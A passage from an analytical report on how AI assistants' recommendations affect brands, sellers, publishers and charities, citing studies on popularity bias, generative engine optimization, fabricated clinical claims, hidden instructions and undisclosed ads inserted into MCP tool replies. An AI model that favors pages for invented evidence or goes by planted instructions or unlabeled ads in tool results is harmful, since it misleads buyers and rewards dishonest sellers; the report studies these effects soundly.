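The results by market only partly fit this defense. The penalty for an invented name was 0.56 places in insurance and 0.68 in fashion and beauty, although an unknown perfume is a much smaller risk than an unknown insurer. But people buy perfume partly for the name, so a model that imitates their tastes would also rank an unknown perfume lower for that reason. The comparison between Nike and Mizuno is also hard to reconcile with the claim that models treat popularity as a sign of quality, because Nike, the more popular brand, should then have ranked higher. The result fits better with a simpler rule, that a known company is safer than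 an unknown one.

A better test would give the invented brand the kinds of evidence that a known name stands in for, such as independent test results, a return policy and a license number, and measure how much of the gap remains. There is some reason to expect it to shrink. According to Monaco and colleagues, *Incumbent Advantage* (Chu and Hou, 2026), a study of skincare recommendations, suggests that authoritative-sounding marketing can overcome the dominance of known brands. But that marketing included unverified or invented clinical claims, so the result does not show that models weigh real evidence well. Monaco and colleagues also propose comparing recommendations with an independent list of products matched on price and specification, and testing real brands founded after the model's training ended, with web search on.

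An assistant can judge quality accurately and still reward brands out of proportion to it. Suppose 95% of shoes from known brands last a year, compared with 90% from unknown brands. An assistant that always recommends the known brand improves each buyer's odds by five percentage points. It also sends unknown brands no sales, although nine in ten of their shoes last a year. Those brands then never collect the reviews that could show which of them are excellent.

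Popularity is also weaker evidence of quality when earlier recommendations helped create it. Download counts alone were enough to turn middling songs into hits among human listeners. If assistants made a shoe popular, its popularity partly reflects their earlier advice, so the next buyer can learn less about the shoe from it. The case for trusting popular brands is therefore strongest now, while most of their popularity still comes from people, and it will weaken as more sales pass through assistants.

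### How a small tilt concentrates sales

A slight preference does little harm when thousands of advisers have different favorites. In an invented example, a million people want to buy one of ten equally good running shoes, and each person follows one adviser's recommendation. Advisers each recommend their favorite shoe 19% of the time and each of the other nine 9% of the time.

| Who gives the advice | Sales of the top shoe | Sales of the second | Sales of each other shoe |
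|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands of shop workers with evenly spread favorites | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Three equally used assistants, two with the same favorite | 157,000 | 123,000 | 90,000 |
| Three equally used assistants, all with the same favorite | 190,000 | 90,000 | 90,000 |

The tilt is the same in every row. The shop workers' favorites cancel out, but the assistants tend to favor the same shoe, so it sells more than twice as much as any rival.

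The tilt can also compound. Suppose each new generation of models recommends shoes in proportion to the sales the last generation produced, then adds the same tilt. The ratio of the top shoe's sales to each rival's is multiplied by about 2.1 (19/9) every time, so its share of sales rises from 19% to 33% and then to 51%. Real markets would move more slowly, because many people ignore the advice and models do not learn directly from sales. If only 30% of buyers followed an assistant and the rest spread their purchases evenly, the top shoe's share in the first generation would be 12.7%.

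How much real assistants agree therefore matters. In *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?*, Żatuchin (2026) put 250 questions about software, consulting, fintech, e-commerce and health technology to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar Pro, and counted mentions of 50 brands. All three systems mentioned the same brand most often on 57% of the questions in February 2026 and 61% in September. The brands' shares of recommendations hardly changed over that period (rank correlation 0.994). Żatuchin is also affiliated with a company in this business, Rankfor.AI.

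Larger companies got more recommendations, but recommendations were less concentrated than revenue in all five industries. Żatuchin measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which for ten brands is 0 when all have equal shares and 0.9 when one has everything. The coefficient was 0.19 for recommendations and 0.81 for revenue among software companies, and 0.23 and 0.45 among consulting firms.

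This may suggest that assistants could spread business more widely than the market does now, and smaller brands on these lists may well gain from being named beside much larger ones. But Deloitte, McKinsey and BCG each appeared in at least 70% of the answers about consulting, often together, and a client who reads such an answer will usually hire only one of them. If most clients hire the first firm named, sales could be far more concentrated than mentions, and McKinsey would gain most. It came second to Deloitte in total mentions but first once Żatuchin gave more weight to names that appeared earlier.

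## How sellers adapt to what assistants reward

When an assistant's default rewards some feature, sellers have a reason to add it. Suppose a shoemaker finds that stating a shoe's weight raises the shoe's exposure by 20 units per 1,000 questions. If one unit in ten leads to a sale and each sale brings $30 in profit, stating the weight earns $60 per 1,000 questions, or $6,000 over 100,000 questions. The shoemaker will add the weight if it costs less than $6,000 to do so.

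Sellers can learn what an assistant rewards by trying different pages and comparing its answers, even if nobody publishes the criteria. But the testing is only worthwhile if those criteria stay the same for long enough. When an update switched Gemini's preference from the bottom row of a shopping page to the top, anything sellers had learned about the bottom row became useless.

Generative engine optimization (GEO) means writing pages so that assistants are more likely to cite or recommend them. Sellers can change a page's title, headings and machine-readable product data, which mainly affect whether a search finds the page. They can also change the main text, which mainly affects how the model uses the page after reading it.

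### The 40% figure and later tests

Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) named the practice in *GEO* and tested nine ways of rewriting a page. For each question, they gave GPT-3.5 the top five Google results, with one of the five rewritten. They measured each page's share of the words in the answer, giving more weight to words near the beginning. Adding quotations raised the rewritten page's share from 19.3% to 27.2%, a relative gain of 41%. Adding statistics raised it to 25.2%. Repeating search keywords, an old trick for search engines, lowered it to 17.7%, and a more authoritative tone made no significant difference.

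The experiment always gave the model the rewritten page, so it could not show whether a search would have found it. Marketers still often quote the result as a promise of 40% more visibility in ChatGPT. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026) reviewed 45 studies and found none that showed a lasting effect across several assistants, either on whether the assistants find a page or on what readers do next. In a study of one website's traffic, visits from ChatGPT grew 5.7-fold after the owners optimized some pages, but visits to the pages they left alone also grew, by a factor of 3.5, because more people were using ChatGPT.

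Rewriting can even make a page harder to find. In *SAGEO Arena*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built a system that searches 171,003 web pages, ranks the results and writes an answer. Rewriting only the main text reduced a page's presence among the top 20 search results by about 9% and its citations by 6%, according to Martinez. The system's first search step matches words, so rewriting may have hurt pages by removing words that people search for. Improving titles, headings and product data reduced these losses.

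*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) measured how early an answer cites a page, which matters more to a seller than the number of words about it. It tested nine ways of rewriting pages in six subject areas, and only three of the 54 combinations significantly improved a page's position, by 0.18 to 0.36 places. Putting a retail product's page first among those the model read moved it up 2.77 places. No rewriting method worked with Claude 3.5 Haiku.

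Methods that learn from a model's rankings do better than fixed rules. *E-GEO* (2025) used 13,746 shopping requests matched with Amazon listings, and its automatically tuned rewriting instructions beat all fifteen handwritten rules. Kong, Wang and colleagues (*Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, 2026) tested five methods on current assistants. They published web pages for 80 invented brands, with six versions of each product that were identical except for their text and very small differences in price. In ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, the version written by a method that adjusts its text according to the rankings it gets came first for 66% to 76% of brands, compared with 17% by chance.

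That large effect does not carry over to every model. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which received the same text directly, ranked that method's versions last on average. Each pair of the three assistants agreed on the best version for only 49% to 66% of brands. Kong and colleagues gave the assistants the pages' addresses, so the test did not measure whether the assistants would have found them on their own.

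### What it takes to beat a known brand

Chu and Hou tested what an unknown skincare brand needs in order to beat a famous one. They gave GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash lists of ten products, one from a real brand such as CeraVe and nine from invented brands. When the price, rating, number of reviews and ingredients were the same, the models recommended the real brand in all 670 valid trials.

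The advantage disappeared when the products differed. In head-to-head comparisons, an invented brand with clearly better specifications won about 97% of the time. With a rating 0.1 star higher and everything else equal, it won 64% of the time. Chu and Hou estimate that a rating 0.075 stars higher, a 7.3% discount or 1.6 times as many reviews would be enough for the invented brand to win half the time. They found similar patterns for charging cables and batteries.

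The 0.075-star figure averages results from three models that responded very differently to ratings. With a 0.1-star advantage, the invented brand won 92% of the time with GPT-4o mini and 83% with Gemini, but only 22% with Claude. Its win rate with Claude never rose above about 43%, even with much larger rating advantages.

Chu and Hou then made the specifications equal again and added marketing language to the invented brand's description. The brand won 73% of comparisons when the description claimed scientific or medical authority, including an invented clinical trial, and 51% when it claimed popularity with other customers. With warnings about limited stock or other sales pressure, it won 10% to 13%, not far above the roughly 4% that an invented brand won without any marketing.

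In the study, the authority claims were worth an estimated 0.17 extra stars or a 15.3% discount, which is about $3 on a $20 moisturizer. The star figure is rough. At the low end of the margin of error, the claims were worth about 0.09 stars, and at the high end, they got a product chosen more often than any rating advantage in the experiment did.

A search step could change these results. In a small test, Chu and Hou gave the models only the five descriptions whose wording was closest to the request. When no rival was optimizing, the real brand was never among the five, so the models never recommended it. The Italian study found no such effect, partly because the assistants searched for popular brands by name.

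### When every brand optimizes

In their last experiment, Chu and Hou varied how many of the nine invented brands made authority claims, while the known brand kept a neutral description. The payoff is how much making the claims raises a brand's chance of being the single brand recommended. The last column shows the sum of these chances for all the invented brands.

| Invented brands making claims | Known brand's share | Payoff to each brand making claims | Share of each brand that abstains | Invented brands' combined share |
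|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | – | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 19.8% | 0.802 | 0% | 80.2% |
| 3 | 55.0% | 0.150 | 0% | 45.0% |
| 6 | 75.4% | 0.041 | 0% | 24.6% |
| 9 | 93.8% | 0.007 | – | 6.2% |

The first brand to make the claims takes most of the known brand's recommendations. When all nine brands make them, the claims no longer distinguish the products, and the models mostly return to recommending the known brand. Brands that made no such claims while others did received no recommendations in 1,414 trials.

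Chu and Hou compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by acting selfishly but all end up worse off than if they had all held back. The comparison is inexact because the nine invented brands would get nothing if they all held back, so a payoff of 0.007 each leaves them slightly better off.

Costs would also limit the contest. Suppose 100,000 people ask, every recommendation leads to a sale, and each sale brings $10 in profit. With six brands, the payoff is $41,000 for each, but with nine it is only $7,000. If making the claims costs $20,000, some of the nine would do better to stay out.

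A real CeraVe would also respond. It could cite its own dermatologists, and a lone challenger would then probably gain much less than 0.802.

In other experiments, gains also shrank as more sellers optimized, but the results differ on who benefits. In the tests by Puerto and colleagues, the average gain fell toward zero as adoption became universal. When Aggarwal and colleagues added citations to all five pages, the page that Google had ranked fifth gained 115% in visibility and the top page lost 30%. They saw this as a chance for small websites to compete. But their pages had different content, whereas Chu and Hou's products differed only in name, so once the claims matched, the models had little besides the name to distinguish them.

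### Better products, clearer facts and false signals

A seller can respond to what assistants reward by improving the product. If an assistant favors highly rated shoes, a shoemaker can use stronger glue, get fewer complaints and earn a better rating. The better shoes also help buyers who never use an assistant, but improving a product is slow and expensive.

A seller can also publish true information that was missing or hard to find. If a page says a shoe comes in wide sizes, an assistant can recommend the shoe to someone with wide feet. Adding a fact is different from rewording existing ones, which barely moved pages in the Italian study.

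Sellers can also invent evidence. Kong and colleagues checked rewritten product descriptions against the product specifications and found unsupported numbers in all 80 descriptions that one method had rewritten by adding statistics. A model given only the page cannot distinguish a real clinical trial from an invented one described in the same words, so it rewards both equally. Inventing a trial costs almost nothing, which puts honest sellers at a disadvantage.

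Many claims, such as "clinically proven" with no source, are harder to classify. Martinez proposes judging a rewrite by whether the facts stay true, readers can verify the evidence, the page avoids hidden instructions to the model, and the seller discloses its commercial interest and treats competitors fairly. By that standard, fluent and professional writing can still be manipulation.

Sellers who repeatedly use honest methods can also drift toward making false claims. Xu, Guo and Xiong (2026) simulated five rounds between a seller and a platform that warned its model about manipulation in *Mechanism Design for Generative Engine*. The seller used AutoGEO, a method that *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) evaluates on both visibility and the usefulness of answers. Unsupported claims still accumulated, and both the pages and the answers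 ended up worse than with no optimization.

Xu and colleagues propose rewarding useful changes as well as penalizing suspicious ones. Their system gives each page a suspicion score and lowers it, up to a limit, for every checkable fact that a rewrite makes easier to find. A page for earbuds would earn credit for highlighting their battery life and weight, but none for calling them "industry-leading." On a combined measure of resistance to manipulation and usefulness, the system beat the best alternative by an average of 12.1 percentage points.

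This gives sellers a reason to bring out facts, but it checks a rewrite only against the seller's original page. A false claim about battery life on that page would still earn credit. To catch it, the platform would need evidence from someone other than the seller, such as a testing laboratory.

### Advertising to software agents

An agent shopping for shoes often gets its information from outside tools, such as a price-comparison service. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way for agents to call these tools. The agent sends a request to a server, and the tool's reply, which can contain advertising the user may never see, goes into the text the model reads.

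In November 2026, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues contacted 101,363 open MCP servers and found evidence of advertising to agents on 579, or 0.57% (*Ads for Agents*, 2026). They also found it in 52 of 122,656 software packages that people can run on their own computers. Such advertising is therefore still rare, although 173 advertising networks already offer it in some form.

Most of the ads the researchers could trace came from the tool's own provider. The majority were affiliate links, which pay the provider a commission if someone buys. The provider may have added such a link to a product it would have listed anyway, so the link does not prove that payment influenced the recommendation. Only nine servers had ads that the researchers could identify as sponsored items inserted by the provider.

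Repeating the same request returned nearly the same ads, but changing the topic or adding an intention to buy changed many of them. The disclosures did not change in this way. Only 9.3% of the ads had an explicit sponsored label, and 64.9% of the links hid where they led.

Shopping agents in the mock-store experiment chose products less often when they had a "Sponsored" tag, which gives providers a reason to leave the tag off. Even when an ad is labeled, the model may drop the label when writing its answer. Pouryousef and colleagues therefore propose that tools attach a standard record to each ad, naming the advertiser, the reason the ad was shown and the link's destination. The user's software could then display this record regardless of what the model writes.

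The figures count servers without measuring how much each is used, so one popular shopping tool could carry more advertising than hundreds of obscure ones. The study also could not inspect 159,724 servers that require a login.

### When adaptation helps buyers

Optimization can help buyers even when it adds no information. Berman and Katona (2013), in *The Role of Search Engine Optimization in Search Marketing*, show this with a model of two websites competing for the top place in a search engine. The search engine gives each site a score:

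s = q + αe + ε

Here q is the site's quality, e is its effort to influence the ranking, α is how much that effort counts, and ε is the search engine's error in judging quality. Effort costs e²/2, and the site earns v from each visitor. In this model, the most profitable level of effort is proportional to v.

Without paid links, moderate search engine optimization helps buyers when better sellers earn more from each customer, and harms them when worse sellers do. Suppose the maker of a durable shoe earns $30 per sale and the maker of a flimsy one earns $10. The first will put three times as much effort into optimization, which helps correct the search engine's mistakes. If the flimsy shoe instead earns more because it is cheap to make, its maker will put in more effort and push the worse product up the rankings.

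With paid links, optimization favors the better site in either case. Buyers who land on the worse site keep looking and find the better one through its ad, so the worse site gains less from coming first. This depends on buyers being willing to check another link. Someone who accepts an assistant's only suggestion does not check another, and neither does an agent that buys the first suitable shoe. Paid links therefore probably protect the better site less on assistants than on search engines.

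False claims may also work for longer when buyers can't easily recognize a bad product once they have it. A shoe that falls apart leads to returns and poor reviews, which assistants can read, so a false claim about its durability may soon stop working. A moisturizer's results vary from person to person, so a buyer who sees no improvement can't easily tell whether the seller invented the clinical trial.

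## Which sources assistants cite and what happens to publishers

A shoemaker can profit from an assistant's answer without anyone visiting its website, as long as people buy the shoes. A magazine that tests shoes usually needs readers to visit its pages, because it earns money from advertisements and subscriptions.

An assistant can use the magazine's findings in an answer, cite the magazine with a link, and send it a visitor who clicks the link. Each can happen without the others, and only the visit brings in advertising revenue. A model may repeat a test result it learned in training without citing anything, and a reader who sees a citation may have no reason to click on it.

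### How generative search picks sources

Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, put 4,706 questions to ordinary Google search and to five generative search systems, which read web pages and write an answer from them. One of the five was AI Overviews, the summaries Google places on many of its results pages. On average, 53% of the websites an overview drew on were not among Google's top ten results for the same question, and 27% were not in the top 100.

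The systems differed widely in how many web pages they used. Perplexity's Sonar retrieved an average of 14 pages per question, while GPT-4o typically cited none when it could decide whether to search. Answering from memory, GPT-4o made no mistakes on 249 questions about capital cities, but it did badly on news. For example, when asked how the boxer Ricky Hatton had died, it said he was alive.

*How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) compared the sources used by ordinary Google search, AI Overviews and the Gemini 2.5 Flash model on 11,500 questions in December 2025. It measured overlap as the number of sources two lists share divided by the number of different sources across both. Overviews and ordinary search scored 0.18, which means that two lists of nine sources have about three in common. Overviews and Gemini scored only 0.11, although Google makes both.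 Low overlap is not new, since Google's ordinary results had even less in common with Bing's, but few publishers ever depended on Bing.

Popular websites are less prominent in generative systems than in ordinary search. One of the 1,000 most popular sites was the first source for 52.7% of questions in ordinary search, 40.0% in AI Overviews and 32.6% in Gemini. The generative systems also cited government and university sites less, and Google's own sites, such as YouTube, more. This is compatible with the advantage of known brands in product recommendations, because a little-known website can recommend a well-known brand.

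A publisher can also lose a citation when its page hasn't changed. When Kirsten and colleagues repeated their questions two months later, only 18% of the source pages for AI Overviews were the same, compared with 45% of the pages in ordinary search results. Grossman and colleagues found that replacing "what is" with "what's" could change an overview's sources.

### Which news outlets get the citations

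Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, studied 366,087 citations in AI search models' answers to real users' questions. The users asked these questions from March to May 2025 on a website where people compare answers from two models. About 9% of the citations went to news outlets.

| | OpenAI | Google | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of news citations going to the 20 most-cited outlets | 67.3% | 31.9% | 28.5% |
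| Share going to left-leaning outlets | 14.5% | 26.3% | 23.6% |
| Share going to right-leaning outlets | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Share going to high-quality outlets | 96.2% | 92.2% | 89.7% |

Reuters received 22.8% of the news citations from OpenAI's models, and the Associated Press received 12.2%. Most citations from all three companies' models went to outlets in the political center, but left-leaning outlets received many times more than right-leaning ones. Yang's measure of political lean is based on which outlets registered Democrats and Republicans shared on Twitter, so it describes an outlet's audience, not the cited article. The study also can't show whether the models left out right-leaning articles that were just as good, because it has no count of the articles available on each question.

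In 1,534 comparisons where both answers cited news, neither the political lean nor the quality of the cited outlets was significantly associated with which answer users preferred. This gave the companies little reason to change which outlets their assistants cite.

The lean could come from what the articles say or from who published them. Dai, Cao and colleagues conclude that the publisher matters more (*Media Source Matters More Than Content*, 2025, cited by Grossman and colleagues). *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) separates the two effects with an experiment. Models had to choose one of three articles about the same event, from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet, with the outlets' names either shown or removed. Showing the names changed the choices substantially, and most models favored left-leaning and centrist outlets. Telling the models to avoid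 bias did little to reduce this preference and sometimes strengthened it.

As with the invented insurer, a name can be useful evidence, but a model that relies on it will also undervalue a good article from an outlet it rates as untrustworthy.

### When the citation is wrong

Hours before a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua, an AI Overview in Grossman and colleagues' data named Paul as the winner. It cited several sources, but the claim appeared in only one, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account.

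The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC on one of the largest tests of errors in assistants' answers about news. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put news questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. According to the German broadcaster DW, journalists reviewed 3,000 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. AIB, an association of broadcasters, reports in *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* that 45% of answers had at least one significant problem. Sourcing was the most common problem, with serious faults such as missing, misleading or incorrect attributions in 31% of answers, while 20% had major errors of accuracy. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of its sourcing.

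The blind review kept journalists from favoring one assistant over another, but they could still be hard on assistants in general, and public broadcasters compete with assistants for readers. The October 2025 results were slightly better than those of the BBC's first round that February, when more than half of the answers had significant problems. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* calls the October study the second round and reports that the broadcasters want to continue the research on a rolling basis. Companies have since replaced the models, so the 45% figure applies only to the 2025 versions.

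A false attribution can be worse for a publisher than no citation. A reader may blame the BBC for a mistake the assistant made, and only someone who opens the link will find out that the BBC didn't make it.

### How many readers still click

When the Pew Research Center published its browsing data in July 2025, Fortune (2025) declared that AI Overviews were "eating search." *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, a later paper by Pew's researchers (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), describes the study, which recorded the browsing of 900 American adults during March 2025. People clicked an ordinary result on 8% of pages with an overview and 15% of pages without one. They clicked one of the overview's first three sources on only 1% of pages with an overview, so each of those sources got, on average, about one visit per 300 citations.

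These figures can't show that the overviews caused the difference. Google displays overviews more often for questions, and people may need fewer clicks to answer a question than to find a shop. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for the length and form of each search and for differences between people. But they collected the results pages in April, after the searches, so some people recorded as seeing an overview may not have seen it.

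In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) used a randomized experiment to measure how the overviews affect clicks to websites. In January 2026, they recruited 1,065 Americans who used Chrome on a desktop computer. A browser extension hid the overviews from one group and moved the other results up to fill the space. Over 95% of that group did not notice a change or were unsure. On searches that triggered an overview, people made 0.61 clicks per search on ordinary websites when the extension hid it and 0.38 when it didn't, a reduction of 38%. A revised version of the study puts the reduction at 39.8%. On searches without an overview, the two groups clicked about equally often, as expected, since the extension had nothing to hide.

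Overviews appeared in 42% of searches, so clicks across all searches fell by less, from 0.64 to 0.52 per search, or about a fifth. Almost all of the decline came from overviews at the very top of the page. People did not search more often to make up for the missing clicks, and the study found no change in clicks on ads, though it could have missed a small one.

People who saw overviews were no more satisfied with Google than those who didn't. This weakens the argument that publishers' losses come from making the service better, although a satisfaction survey after two weeks might not detect a few seconds saved on each search. Google has argued that the visitors it still sends are more valuable, but in an article for ProMarket, Agarwal and Sen report that people in both groups stayed on websites for about the same time and left as quickly.

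A third group had to use AI Mode, Google's conversational search, and made 0.36 clicks per search. Many of them quit the study or found ways around the extension, so this figure describes the people who were willing to stay. Still, it suggests that publishers could lose more traffic if search becomes conversational.

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, found a smaller effect at Wikipedia. They compared about 500,000 English articles with their German versions, and a slightly larger number with their French versions, before and after Google launched overviews in the United States in May 2024. Visits from search engines to the English articles fell by about 5% relative to the other versions, or roughly 100 million visits a month. The 5% figure comes from the paper's October 2026 revision, though some papers still quote an estimate of about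 15%.

The 5% loss is consistent with the experiment. Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, so if American readers account for the whole loss, their visits fell by 12% to 14%. Overviews also appeared on only some searches in 2024. A publisher could lose much more today if its readers are mostly American and ask questions that an overview can answer.

Commercial figures are higher. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* cites an analysis from SparkToro and Similarweb, which both sell data to marketers, in which as many as 68% of American Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click to another website. That figure doesn't measure AI's effect, because many searches lead to no click even without AI. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, half of all searches led to no click on an ordinary website when the extension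 hid the overviews.

Individual publishers report severe losses. According to *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), the music site Stereogum blames overviews for a 70% loss of advertising revenue, and the travel blog The Planet D closed after its traffic fell by 90%. Business Insider's visits from search fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, and it cut 21% of its staff. Overviews can't explain all of that decline, because they did not exist for the first two of those three years and Google also changed its ranking system in August 2024.

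### Blocked crawlers and paid licenses

AI companies collect web pages with programs called crawlers, which a website can ask to stay away through a public file called robots.txt. Google lets websites use this file to keep their pages out of Gemini's training and answers while keeping them in ordinary search. Grossman and colleagues found 21 well-known publishers that Gemini never cited, including the BBC, Reuters, Nature and Consumer Reports, and all 21 had opted out of Gemini this way.

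The same request does not apply to AI Overviews. At the time of the study, a publisher could leave the overviews only by leaving Google Search. Yet overviews also cited the blocking sites less than ordinary search did, even after the researchers accounted for each site's popularity and type. The blocking sites may differ in some other way, such as having more articles behind a paywall.

Blocking AI crawlers may also reduce visits to publishers' sites. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) found that about 75% of top news publishers had blocked these crawlers, starting in mid-2023. Within six weeks of blocking, publishers' visits fell by about 7% relative to those that had not yet blocked. Some of those visits could have come from crawlers, but a panel of human users showed a similar drop, with a wider margin of error. Zhao and Berman suggest that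 people visited less because they saw the outlet's name in fewer answers. However, chatbots sent news sites very few readers at the time. Publishers also chose when to block, so something else may have changed at the same time.

A licensing deal, in which an AI company pays a publisher for the right to use its material, can reopen an assistant's access to that material. The deal could increase citations because the assistant can now read the articles, or because the company favors its partners.

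There are signs that companies' deals with sources are connected to which sources their assistants cite. Reddit has a data-sharing agreement with Google, and Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan note that Google's AI overviews cite Reddit very often even though it rarely ranks near the top of ordinary results. In Yang's data, the five news outlets that OpenAI's models cited most were Reuters, the Associated Press, the Financial Times, Axios and Time. All except Reuters had licensing deals with OpenAI by then. The New York Times, which is suing OpenAI, was among Perplexity's 20 most-cited outlets but not OpenAI's.

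This doesn't show that payment leads to more citations. Yang did not test for it, and the Associated Press would be a sensible source even without a deal. Reddit, too, has discussions of almost any product a person might ask about. A better test would compare how often assistants cite an outlet before and after it signs a deal, using both the paying company's assistant and those of companies that didn't pay. If citations rose only in the paying company's assistant, the deal would be the likely cause. To tell whether they rose because the assistant gained access to the outlet's pages or because the company favored its partner, researchers would also need to compare outlets that leave their pages open to the same assistant for free.

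### What pays for the next source

Suppose a magazine spends $2,000 testing running shoes, its article is the first ordinary result for 400,000 searches, and it earns three cents from each visit. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, the first result got 0.23 clicks per search when the extension hid an overview at the top of the page, and 0.12 when people saw it. At those rates, the magazine gets 92,000 visits without the overview and earns $2,760, a profit of $760. With the overview, it gets 48,000 visits and earns $1,440, a loss of $560. The overview can still use the results of this year's test, but the magazine has no reason to pay for another one.

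Peyronnet (2026), in *When Search Eats the Web*, turns this problem into a mathematical model. Each publisher has a quality θ between 0 and 1, and search engines keep a share e of the value of its pages by answering questions themselves. The publisher can leave its pages open to crawlers or close them:

Income if open = r(1 − e)θ

Income if closed = ωθ − κ

Let r be the revenue per unit of quality from search visits, ω the revenue per unit of quality from alternatives such as subscriptions and licenses, and κ the fixed cost of closing. If r = 10, ω = 6 and κ = 2 (invented values), every publisher stays open until e reaches 0.6. When e is 0.8, the best publisher would earn 2 if open and 4 if closed, so it closes. A publisher with a quality of 0.4 would earn 0.8 if open and 0.4 if closed, so it stays open. Publishers with a quality above 0.5, the better half, leave the open web.

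The publishers that stay also earn less and produce less, while their old pages go out of date. Past a certain value of e, new pages no longer replace the expiring ones, and the open web shrinks until almost nothing is left. A single search engine that planned for the long run would keep e below that value. With several engines, each one that holds back takes the full loss but gets only part of the benefit, so together they push e closer to that value. A user who would miss the magazine has the same problem, because one person's click will not save it.

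The model shows how a collapse could happen, but it is not a forecast. Nobody has measured e, and the result assumes that revenue from search visits funds most of what people publish. Some publishing doesn't rely on that revenue: volunteers write Wikipedia, and taxes or license fees pay for many public broadcasters. Publishers that leave the open web can also sell their work to AI companies. In that case the open web gets worse, but an assistant whose operator can afford to license the work may not.

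Sellers' own pages would survive too, because sales pay for them. An assistant that can no longer read the magazine's shoe test can still read the shoemaker's description, but it has less independent evidence to check that description against. For product advice, this seems a more realistic danger than the web running out of content.

Publishers show little sign so far of producing less news. Zhao and Berman found no fall in job postings for editors and writers compared with other jobs. Publishers added interactive features, which are harder for a model to reproduce, but did not publish more text. Earlier fears about Google News also proved mostly wrong. When it became unavailable in Spain, visits to Spanish publishers fell because the service had been sending them readers. But Google News had to send people to other sites to read articles, which AI Overviews often don't do.

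If visits no longer pay for new work, AI companies could pay publishers directly. Grossman and colleagues call for arrangements such as negotiated licenses or a fee each time a crawler collects a page. Agarwal and Sen point out that a license can replace advertising income but not the subscribers a publisher gains from visits. Large publishers can also negotiate deals that a small one, such as a travel blog, can't, and a publisher that gets most of its income from license fees depends heavily on the company paying them.

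Paying publishers for each citation would include small ones, but a publisher whose page shaped the answer without being cited would earn nothing. Publishers would also have the same reason as sellers to write whatever gets them cited.

Peyronnet notes that researchers have tried to calculate each page's contribution to an answer with the Shapley value, a method from game theory. The calculation considers every order in which the pages could be added and credits each page with the value it adds on average. This can reward a page that the answer used but did not cite, but it doesn't distinguish original work from copies. Suppose an answer is worth $1 and needs one fact, which appears in the magazine's test and in a blog that copied it. Either page is enough, so each gets 50 cents, although only the magazine paid for the test. If ten blogs copy the fact, the magazine gets about 9 cents.

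## Which charities assistants recommend and whether donors follow

Effective altruism is a movement that looks for ways to do the most good per dollar, wherever the recipients live. Its members often give to the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for mosquito nets, and many rely on GiveWell, a nonprofit that compares charities by cost-effectiveness. In 2026, people involved in the movement ran two informal tests of whether AI assistants give similar advice.

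### Two informal tests

On January 31, two testers spent an hour asking ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok six questions about giving. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 for how well it matched evidence-based charity advice.

| Question | Average score |
|---|---|
| Best charities in the world | 4.3 |
| Best charities to help others | 4.2 |
| Most impactful charities | 3.5 |
| How to help more people | 3.2 |
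| Best non-profits in Africa | 2.2 |
| How to help animals | 1.3 |

The Against Malaria Foundation appeared reliably in the high-scoring answers. For the question about Africa, all three assistants listed the continent's largest nonprofits, probably ranked by revenue, so popularity bias seems to affect charities as well as brands. For the question about animals, they wrote about pets, wildlife and sponsoring individual animals, and hardly mentioned farm animals. When the testers asked about this gap, all three cited data on the scale of the problem. As with Craftsman drills, the models had the information but did not include it when answering an ordinary question.

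The test covered only 18 answers, and the testers scored them by their own judgment. A high score shows agreement with effective altruism, which may not be what the person asking wants. ChatGPT took much of one answer from a single ranking on a website of doubtful quality, so its score could change if that page disappeared.

On May 9, another tester asked seven models, some at several settings, where they would donate money. Eight of the ten answers ranked global health first. Five relied on the movement's principles, and two of those named the movement. Only three mentioned animal welfare. The tester was working from the San Francisco Bay Area and worried that this had influenced the answers, but a commenter who repeated the question without any personal settings got similar ones.

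The version of the model and the wording of the question made more difference. The tester's mother, who gives mainly to local and Catholic charities, asked what the assistants would do with the money, and their answers showed less influence from effective altruism. This seemed to be mostly because she used the free version of ChatGPT, but her wording also played a part. A commenter wrote to Gemini as a parent who had just taken a son to the hospital and wanted to do more for others, and saw nothing like effective altruism in the answers. Another commenter found that answers about Jewish or Muslim giving usually had one paragraph in five or six that recommended high-impact global charities.

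The commenter who wrote as a parent also suggested an explanation. Most people think about giving with a particular cause or place in mind, while effective altruists write much of what exists about giving in general. A model asked a general question may just repeat the most common answer. If so, the default rewards these charities even though nobody at an AI company chose them.

### No large audit yet

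Nobody appears to have published a larger measured audit of which charities assistants recommend. Some marketing reports resemble such an audit. Everything PR's *Red Cross Owns Nonprofit AI* ranks the American Red Cross first among 28 nonprofits, with 9.4% of citations, but the firm describes its figures as modeled estimates, not measured rankings. Everything PR's *We Asked 5 AI Engines for the Best Charity* puts Doctors Without Borders first with 14% and the Against Malaria Foundation third with 10%. Conductor's *2026 AI Search & AI Overview Benchmarks* (2026) draws on more than 14 million real citations of nonprofit websites, but its nonprofits include Harvard, the Mayo Clinic and credit unions.

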